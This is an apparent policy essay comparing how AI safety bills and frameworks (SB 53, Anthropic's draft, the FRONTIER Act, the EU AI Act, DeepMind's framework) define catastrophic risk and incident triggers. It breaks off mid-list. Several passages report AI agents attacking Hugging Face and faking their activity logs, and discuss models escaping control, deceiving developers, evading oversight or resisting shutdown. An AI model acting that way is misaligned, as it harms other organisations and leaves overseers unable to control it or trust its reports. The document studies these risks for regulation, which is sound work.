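Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also pointed out that the draft's pathways omit fraud and cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control.

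*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on the blog thezvi, includes comments by Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode. He was more concerned about how much the government would have to prove. The Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk above the threshold and explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension could prevent the disaster, and the judge would not have to defer to the department's view.

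Calvin also objected that the draft tells the court to consider the harm a suspension would do, but not the harm of leaving the model running. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the harm from a suspension includes harm to the developer, its users and the public. This part of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a judge would weigh these harms only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Still, the government's lawyers could not quote the statute on the harm of waiting, as a company's lawyers could on the harm of a suspension.

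The draft bill would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin's most serious point was that it would probably be harder to get a court order against a dangerous model under the bill than it is now. Eight states are already suing OpenAI and have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

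Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, tested the thresholds against the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the attack "would not trigger anything" because it caused fewer than 50 deaths and less than $1 billion in damage, but that any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have to report it. He also argued that an emergency power should let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI might be impossible to undo.

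### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. He said the threshold figures came directly from California law and did not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. But he also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" to make the national standard as strong as possible.

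The first point explains where the figures came from, but it doesn't justify using them as grounds for switching off a model. SB 53 gives nobody the power to do that, so California had no reason to ask whether the figures would suit that purpose.

The point about other tools is only partly convincing. Liability makes companies more careful, but it compensates victims only after a disaster, and can't compensate anyone if the disaster is large enough. Suspending a model could prevent a disaster, but CNA reports that the draft would prohibit every other federal department, agency and officer from doing so. Cimino says the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If both are right, a court might have to decide which part of the act prevails.

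Anthropic has a practical interest in the answer because US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and that access resumed the next day. Officials did not have to show a risk to more than 50 people to impose those controls. Mowshowitz uses the episode to argue for a formal power to stop models quickly, because the improvised one did lasting damage to relations with allies.

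The same episode helps explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. He thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". The draft would also let a court suspend a model that the developer was using only internally, a power that earlier proposals often didn't give the government. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement.

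Mowshowitz seems to be wrong about reporting. According to Cimino, the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, with no mention of a minimum amount of harm. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. Hashim also says the draft has ways to deal with containment failures. Mowshowitz's criticism is much stronger about blocking, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that an attack with no casualties revealed an imminent risk of more than 50.

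The word "imminent" would also have been hard to apply. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take control of the entire internet within six to 12 months. A judge who fully accepted that forecast might find the harm foreseeable and far above $1 billion, but not imminent.

### What has happened since

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law, which it admitted were "not precise enough". Cimino also said that the company was working on stricter incident-reporting rules and on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

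Two weeks later, the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that the new majority could pass an AI bill after taking over in January, though the White House may not welcome it.

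Amodei's five principles for legislation, published on 30 November, describe the blocking power differently. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, the government could stop a company from training or running a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

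This was Anthropic's third description of the power in six months. In June, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The September draft required an imminent risk of casualties or dollar losses above a fixed number. The November version relies on capability thresholds, so officials could act without forecasting how many people a model might kill. Somebody would still have to choose those thresholds and decide which safeguards match them.

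The new principles did not satisfy everyone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would not depend on a casualty threshold.

### One number for scope, reporting and blocking

A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses works reasonably well for deciding which disasters a safety framework must cover. The framework deals with possible events, so a developer has to consider an attack like the one in Tokyo before it happens. A somewhat lower threshold would probably not change the framework much, since many of the precautions against an attack that injures 60 people also help against one that injures 30.

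The same number works badly as a reporting threshold if it refers to harm that has already occurred. The main reason to report incidents is to learn from them before a larger one, and most of that benefit is lost if the law requires a report only after the 51st casualty. An unreported incident may leave other developers exposed to a failure that somebody has already seen, whereas an unnecessary report takes a few days of work.

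One alternative is to apply the same number to the harm that could have happened. In April, Anthropic supported an Illinois bill, SB 3261, whose reporting system would cover incidents that could result in the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, according to Fortune (2026). This wording might include the Hugging Face attack, but the developer would have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been, and would have a reason to guess low. A trigger such as unauthorised access to another company's computers is easier to apply, because investigators can usually establish it without estimating what could have happened.

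A rule for blocking models can give strange results if it sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose that over the next month one model has a 20% chance of helping to kill 40 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill 60. The expected number of deaths is 8 for the first model and 0.06 for the second. Only the second could exceed the casualty threshold, so the government could ask a court to suspend only that one. The request would succeed only if the judge considered such a small risk sufficient.

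The decision also depends on how long a hearing takes. Suppose that wrongly suspending a model for five days would cost its developer and users $500 million, and that the disaster officials fear would cost $50 billion. Suspending the model before the hearing is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster during those five days is above

$500 million / $50 billion = 1%.

If officials misuse the power, the average cost of a suspension rises, so it takes a higher chance of disaster to justify one. This supports both Anthropic's case for a judge and Mowshowitz's case for speed. A court could meet both concerns by immediately allowing a suspension of a few days and holding a full hearing before it expired.

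Congress could lower the casualty threshold for blocking a model to ten, for example, without letting officials block useful products over ordinary accidents, which is industry's usual objection to a lower threshold. The draft's three pathways cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escapes from the developer's control. A model that gives medical advice to 100 million people will probably contribute to a few deaths, however good it is, but the pathways exclude those deaths. If the law had no such limits, a lower threshold could put useful models like this one at risk of being blocked. With the limits, the change would affect only models that might help with an attack or act outside their developers' control, and few people would want to keep such a model running if it was likely to kill 40 people.

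## Which harms have no death toll or price

Even a threshold of one death would exclude a coup that kills nobody. On 22 May 2014, the Thai army overthrew the civilian government. The generals suspended most of the constitution, censored broadcasters, detained hundreds of politicians, activists and academics, and did not hold another election for almost five years. Nobody died in the takeover, and it destroyed hardly any property. Thailand's economy grew by about 1% that year and 3% the next.

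AI played no part in the coup, but if a frontier model had helped to plan it, SB 53 would not count it as a catastrophe, because deaths and dollar losses would both be close to zero. These are also poor measures of mass surveillance, the decay of institutions and a gradual loss of human control over the economy and the state. Some of these harms would eventually kill people or destroy property, but perhaps too late for anyone to prevent the worst of them.

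### Seizure of political power

A coup depends on many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to occupy television stations, police have to make arrests and officials have to keep collecting taxes. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out, even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse orders. AI could remove this check in four steps:

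1. A government automates the work of its intelligence analysts, drone pilots and much of its police force, because machines are cheaper and faster.
2. Fewer people remain whose refusal could stop an illegal order.
3. A president or general tells the machines to find and detain opponents, and they obey.
4. The same machines predict protests and break them up before a crowd can form.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. Such a regime could begin with very few deaths.

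Such a regime might later kill a great many people, and a death toll could then reveal the harm, but the officials who record deaths would by then work for the regime. The killings might also fall outside SB 53's listed pathways if a person directed them and used conventional weapons. The exclusion for lawful federal activity might apply too, since a government that has seized power can largely decide what is lawful.

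If a model seized power by itself, the takeover would fit the pathway for escaping human control, but it would still need to exceed one of the two thresholds. It might do so if the model emptied the treasury, though the lost money would not be the worst harm of losing a government.

### Surveillance and loss of rights

In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 citizens. Most governments could not afford that many, and each employee can read only a limited number of letters. AI can search everyone's messages and recognise faces on every street camera for much less money.

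The harm then builds without many arrests. People learn that somebody may be watching, so they stop criticising the government and avoid those who do. Opposition groups find it harder to recruit. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a loop in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. She notes that democracies have used such methods too. In Greece, a phone-hacking campaign targeted opposition politicians, and Poland used the spyware Pegasus against civil society groups.

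Nobody can count the articles that journalists decided not to write. Deaths may even fall while this kind of harm occurs. Suppose a surveillance system prevents 200 murders a year and also helps the ruling party find every opposition organiser. A government that measured only deaths would call the system a success. Someone tracking only deaths and economic losses might never detect the harm, let alone in time to act.

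Grey and Segerie instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, and their examples include authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. Counting the people affected would at least provide a measure of the scale of surveillance. But a new tax also affects millions of people, so somebody would have to decide how badly a person must be harmed to be counted.

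### Decaying institutions and Kasirzadeh's argument

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes one decisive event that ends humanity or permanently limits its future, such as a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

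Her argument begins with separate AI systems that each damage one part of society, such as the labour market or the news. Because these parts depend on one another, the damage spreads and each problem makes the others worse. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Past some point, even a modest shock can cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is real. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrust hinders attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises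 to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The blackouts would far exceed SB 53's thresholds, and the cyberattack would fit a listed pathway if no human supervised it. The years of decay beforehand would not count, even though they explain why the world could not recover.

Suppose a blackout contaminates a city's water supply. If residents believed the official warning to boil their water, 20 people would die, but years of fake warnings have taught them to ignore such messages, so 2,000 die. The loss of trust would not show up in the death toll until after the blackout, and investigators might then blame all 2,000 deaths on the water.

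One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy was growing again by 2021. Her argument is more convincing as a warning about very large disasters than about existential ones, and she allows for a weaker version that concerns non-existential catastrophe.

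The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them. She wants oversight bodies in different sectors to share data and look for warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she acknowledges that researchers still don't know which signals would show that society was close to a critical point. Until they do, a legislature would struggle to write a threshold into law, though it could fund monitoring.

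### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of control that could happen without a final shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need capable workers and customers who can pay. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things.

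AI could weaken both kinds of influence if it did most work better and more cheaply than people:

- **In the economy**, a company that kept human managers would lose business to a rival that replaced them. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, and a strike would no longer hurt anyone much.
- **In the state**, taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on workers. The government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated security forces would make protest less of a threat.
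- **In culture**, ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an idea whatever it did to people.

These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from automation could lobby for looser rules and advertise to make automation more popular. Attempts to help could also backfire, because a state that supported everyone who had lost a job would gain power over them. This could happen through people and institutions following their own incentives, without any AI system plotting against anyone.

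In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford food. The harm would then show up in the death toll, but the victims would have little power left to respond.

### Growth with less influence

Before that stage, the economic figures could look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario they call "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy does.

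Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a country produces $1 trillion a year and pays $600 billion of it in wages. Twenty years later, AI has raised output to $5 trillion after inflation, while wages have fallen to $100 billion. The government taxes AI companies and pays citizens $650 billion a year. The table leaves out income from investments.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
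| Wages | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| Government payments | None | $650 billion |
| People's total income | $600 billion | $750 billion |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 2% |
| People's income as a share of output | 60% | 15% |

Suppose output has grown fivefold and people's total income has risen by a quarter. Judged only by economic loss, this would look like a boom, and it would not meet SB 53's dollar test because no property has been lost. But a general strike that would once have stopped the country would now barely slow it down, and about 87% of people's income would depend on payments the government could cut.

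Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments live mainly on revenue from a source such as oil and so depend less on taxpayers. These governments can often ignore their citizens and keep power by paying off the army and the elite. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. The comparison supports the idea that a state's source of money affects how it treats people, but it doesn't show that democracies with AI wealth would decay.

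The researchers suggest better measures of influence, such as AI's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. In the invented country, the wage share would have fallen for years before anybody went hungry, so it could have served as a timely warning, though it would not have shown which company's model was responsible.

### Objections to the gradual scenarios

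The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It argues that if wages disappeared, the income would go to the human owners of capital, who could have AI systems invest their money and tell them truthfully what was happening. A small group would then hold enormous power, and it is hard to see why that group would let itself lose that power. The post's guess is that if AI systems did what people intended, the disempowerment of everyone would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI systems that did not do what people intended.

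A commenter who appears to be Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over the money. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power through a quiet drift, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

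The objection about capital owners is strong, but it does not justify relying on casualty and dollar thresholds. Those thresholds do not capture a takeover of the economy, whether by machines or by a few hundred people.

The post also argues that a slow harm leaves time to respond, whereas a coup does not. This would be a good reason to deal with weapons and cyberattacks first. But people have to notice a harm before they can respond to it, and rising output would make it harder to notice. While they waited, they would also lose some of the influence they needed to respond.

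Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control, and doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude against people. The doubt about collusion does not rebut Kulveit and colleagues, who say that no coordination is necessary. The blog's better argument is that if cheap copies of advanced models spread widely, ownership of AI might stay decentralised enough for checks and balances to survive.

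Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that move towards disaster without serious resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and Hollywood writers have won rules on its use. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union may protect workers better than the United States, for example, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

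This criticism is largely fair, though Jedlička overstates it when he says that both papers include only feedback that makes the risks worse. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why automated security forces might defeat a revolt. His argument also implies that gradual disempowerment might produce a death toll after all, if people fought back. But those people would die in riots or civil war, and SB 53's pathways would rarely connect their deaths to a model.

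### The defence of a narrow definition

Defenders of SB 53's definition can reply that it was never meant to cover every harm AI might cause. Deaths and property losses are proxies for direct, sudden harm, and they work reasonably well for a nerve agent attack. Other harms fall under other laws, such as constitutional protections for speech and privacy, election fraud laws, and competition law.

A definition that included every grave harm might also be impossible to enforce. Suppose a law required developers to prevent "serious damage to democratic institutions", and trust in Congress fell by five points in the year after a company released a chatbot. The chatbot might be responsible, but so might a recession or a bribery scandal. The company could not have forecast the drop, and a regulator could not prove what caused it. Courts might reject such a law too. In August 2025, a federal judge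 struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated free speech rights.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety, as a research field, should include all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on privacy, democracy and concentrated power. They say researchers and governments should judge each effort on its merits instead of separating "catastrophic" harms from "social" ones. This is persuasive for research, where a broad definition punishes nobody. A law must also be enforceable, so legislators have a reason to leave out some harms that researchers should study. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that the boundaries of a field affect whose advice governments hear. Similarly, a company whose legal duties cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control has little reason to hire an expert on surveillance.

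The defence of leaving harms out of the definition is strongest for gradual disempowerment and the decay of institutions. Chin notes that a gradual loss of control has no single responsible agent or defining event, and that much of the work of managing it would have to happen after AI is in use, for example by making sure that people can still meet their basic needs. That is a job for governments, which, unlike developers, can measure wages and change taxes. But SB 53 doesn't give that job to any government body, so the omission is reasonable only if somebody else is watching for these harms.

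Other laws protect people from surveillance less well than the defence suggests. The US Constitution limits government searches, but federal agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Rules written for human investigators may also depend on nobody having time to look at everyone.

The defence fails by its own criteria for a seizure of power. A coup is direct and sudden, and it can be a single incident, so it is much more like the attacks that SB 53 covers than like a slow loss of trust. Other laws forbid coups, but after a successful one, the people who broke those laws control the police and the courts, whereas after a nerve agent attack there is still a government to investigate it.

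Developers could also assess this danger without measuring public trust or predicting wages. They could test whether a model would help an officer plan the arrest of a legislature, or whether it would obey an order to cut off the opposition's phones on election night.

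## Other ways to define catastrophic AI risk

Legislators could define catastrophic risk by what a model can do rather than how many people it might kill, for example by testing whether it would help cut off the opposition's phones. They could also base definitions on events such as the theft of a model, on written descriptions of dangers, or on a scale with several grades. Each approach covers some harms that SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion leave out, but usually makes it harder to know in advance what the law requires.

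### Event triggers

An event trigger requires a developer to act when a particular event happens, however much harm results. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but SB 53 adds a condition to two of them.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or copying of a model's weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
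| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Always | Always |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Outside tests designed to elicit it | Outside tests designed to elicit it |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |

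The condition matters most for theft. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in January. In November, criminals who have bought a copy use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and three patients are injured. Under SB 53, the developer has nothing to report until November, ten months after the theft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn of the theft within days of the developer discovering it.

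The California Legislature used a wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, where a theft of model weights also counts if it causes any property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects. Dealing with a theft that causes $5 million in property damage and injures nobody could be part of a protected employee's job, even though the company wouldn't have to report the theft.

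California has already had to apply its wording to a real event. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. It is reasonable to exclude a stolen laptop, but much less reasonable to exclude an attack in which hundreds of agents break into another company.

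The official may also have spoken too soon, because METR reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks more like deceiving the developer's monitoring than sending unapproved messages does, and the deception trigger requires no injury. OpenAI could still rely on the exclusion for tests, or argue that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

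State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill would have required a report when certain events, such as a model acting without a user's request, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have argued that its agents were acting on request, since it had told them to look for ways into computer systems, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

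*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, so that legislators neither act too early on guesses nor wait too long. On that view, the injury condition is a mistake because it excludes evidence from incidents that legislators could learn from with the least harm. The report concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

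Dropping the condition creates a different problem, because neither text defines "loss of control". This matters less in California, where few malfunctions injure anyone, but it could matter a great deal under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one of every 100,000 the agent keeps running for a few seconds after its user tells it to stop. If each counts as a loss of control, the developer must file 3,650 reports a year. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires an official to review every report, and a fine of up to $1 million a day for a missing one would encourage companies to report everything. Congress could prevent most of this by defining the phrase, for example as a model gaining access to computers that its developer has not authorised it to use.

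OpenAI has proposed something close to that. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify without anyone having to count victims. But the wording joins the two conditions with "and", so an agent that broke in and wiped every disk without reading anything might not qualify. An agent that hid on servers it had rented legitimately would not qualify either. As worded, the proposal would require monitoring for such incidents but would not itself require reporting them to the state.

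### The European Union's definitions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk" and to report any "serious incident". It defines neither term by a number of deaths or euros.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

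This covers much that SB 53 leaves out. The act's preamble mentions harm to democratic processes, so a developer could not ignore a model's usefulness for mass manipulation just because the manipulation would kill nobody. But the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wanted automated security forces could probably bring them under that exemption.

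The phrase "society as a whole" would be hard for developers to plan around by itself, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. As Chin notes, it lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble SB 53's listed pathways. The California law has no equivalent to harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of powerful decision-makers. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but still has to comply with the act in some other way.

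A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is therefore enough, and nobody has to decide whether several deaths belong to a single incident. If courts or investigators linked a chatbot to 60 suicides over two years, each could be a serious incident, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, might notice the pattern by the fifth or sixth. Under SB 53, probably none of the 60 would count. Signatories to the code of practice have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights) and ten to report a death.

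The drawback is uncertainty about borderline cases. The CrowdStrike outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, so it was surely a serious disruption, but it was probably not irreversible. A company whose model had written the faulty update could argue that it owed no report on that ground. An opposing lawyer might call the outage serious harm to property. The word "indirectly" could also cover disasters only slightly connected to AI, such as the overloaded ferry.

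These doubts should shrink over time, because a single office supervises these models and its early decisions can guide later ones. But that is little help to a developer that has to decide this year.

### A Senate definition without numbers

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment to the annual US defence bill that also defines AI risk in words. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

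- substantially help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure in a way that is reasonably likely to have a significant effect on security, the national economy or public health;
- substantially reduce the ability of its developer, its users or the government to oversee, control or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a reasonable risk of any of these outcomes;
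- fall into the hands of, or be developed by, a country such as China or Russia in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of the first four outcomes or benefits such a country.

An escape that injures no one fits the third item, and a theft of model weights fits the last. The fourth covers AI that speeds up its own development, a danger SB 53's definition does not mention. All six refer to "potential", so they can apply even if no harm occurs.

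The words "substantially" and "significant" are vague, since almost any good coding model might substantially help somebody write a cyber weapon. That would be a serious weakness in a law that punished people, but the amendment imposes no duty to report or reduce these risks. It creates an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Two AI companies could share information about a covered risk. They could also agree to delay a dangerous model if they first told the Attorney General in writing what the risk was and what they planned to limit.

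A vague definition does less harm in a permission than in a prohibition, because a company that is unsure whether it qualifies can choose not to use the exemption. If a competitor or customer sued companies that did use it, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose, so a cautious lawyer might advise against a delay that would have made everyone safer. Two companies might also invoke safety to postpone a cheap model that threatened their profits, in which case the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them.

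The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, meaning it had received the text but had not taken it up. The amendment is still a useful example of how much a definition can cover when its drafters do not have to attach a penalty to it.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, so it doesn't require a new forecast of deaths for each model.

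Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a company policy of this kind. It uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes three groups of levels, for misuse by people, machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. A model that could greatly speed up the creation of more powerful models might reach a machine-learning research level even if it had harmed no one. A casualty threshold gives a developer no reason to look for that ability until someone connects it to a death toll.

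DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. Suppose the critical level is 80 points, the alert threshold is 60, and the company expects models to gain at most 15 points between rounds. If a model scores 58 today, the company would expect scores of no more than 73 at the next round, which is below the critical level. But if models gain 25 points instead, one could reach 83 before the company tests again.

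A test score is in some ways more certain than a forecast of casualties, because two laboratories can give a model the same questions and compare the results. But the reviewers found that DeepMind's levels do not cover combined misuse and misalignment, as when a criminal asks a model for modest help with a hack and the model goes much further than he wanted. They also noted that some of the traits behind stealth and situational awareness make a model more useful to customers. The company is therefore working to strengthen abilities that its models must lack for its safety argument to hold.

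A capability level can also be worded so that assessors still have to decide how much harm counts as severe, which the level was supposed to avoid. DeepMind's levels, for example, depend on "severe harm", which its safety case left undefined. OpenAI's April 2025 framework partly avoided this problem with a more concrete test for biological and chemical risk, which is whether a model can give "meaningful" help to people with only basic technical training in creating a known threat. Assessors may disagree about what counts as meaningful, but they can at least design an experiment with novices.

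Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed a federal law that would cover AI models based on their capabilities. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Department of Commerce would decide which models were capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries, and Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. Reportable discoveries include both events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's attempt to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence of abilities, such as being able to attack critical infrastructure or speed up AI development without human help.

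The bill also counts failed attempts, so it would cover many warnings that SB 53 does not. It could also cover a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. However, developers could not tell from the bill alone whether their models were covered, because Commerce would set the thresholds later, after consulting developers and outside experts.

News coverage sometimes presents rules based on other criteria as capability triggers. The FRONTIER Act uses computing power, revenue and spending to decide who is covered, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) is closer to the text in saying that the requirements vary with the size of the developer. Legislators like the bill's criteria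 because they are easier to check than a system's abilities, but lower revenue does not make a company less dangerous.

### Graded scales

Under SB 53, a risk is either catastrophic or not, so an attack with 51 casualties is in a different class from one with 50. A graded scale has more boundaries, so crossing any one of them matters less.

The British government's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst case for each of several dozen emergencies, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid. Officials score several kinds of impact separately from 0 to 5, then combine the scores into an overall level. The bands for deaths and economic cost have been as follows.

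| Level | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both of SB 53's figures fall at level 3, with 51 deaths near the bottom of the band and $1 billion (roughly £750 million) near the top. An event that only just counts as catastrophic in California would therefore be a moderate emergency in Britain on these two scales. The fact that both figures fall at the same level gives some independent support for pairing them, but it doesn't justify the word "catastrophic".

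The register also scores injuries, evacuations, damage to essential services and the environment, and effects on security, public behaviour and international relations. A week-long failure of the water supply could therefore rate highly even if it caused few deaths. An attack with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage, just below both of SB 53's thresholds, would still score 2 for deaths and 3 for cost. Officials score likelihood separately from impact, in five bands from less than 0.2% to more than 25%.

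A legislature could attach a different duty to each level, such as a report at level 1 and an outside audit at level 3. But this approach requires people to make more judgments. Two officials can agree that 45 people died and disagree about how to score public outrage, and the overall level also depends on how much weight each impact gets. The scale also doesn't distinguish among the very worst events, since 1,001 deaths and a million deaths both score 5. The register is meant for emergencies, and the government assesses slower dangers, including long-term changes from AI, separately as "chronic risks".

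The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale adds something the British register lacks, a way of rating accidents that nearly happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Its levels run from 1 to 7, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Officials rate an event on three questions and use the highest answer:

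1. How much radiation reached people and the environment?
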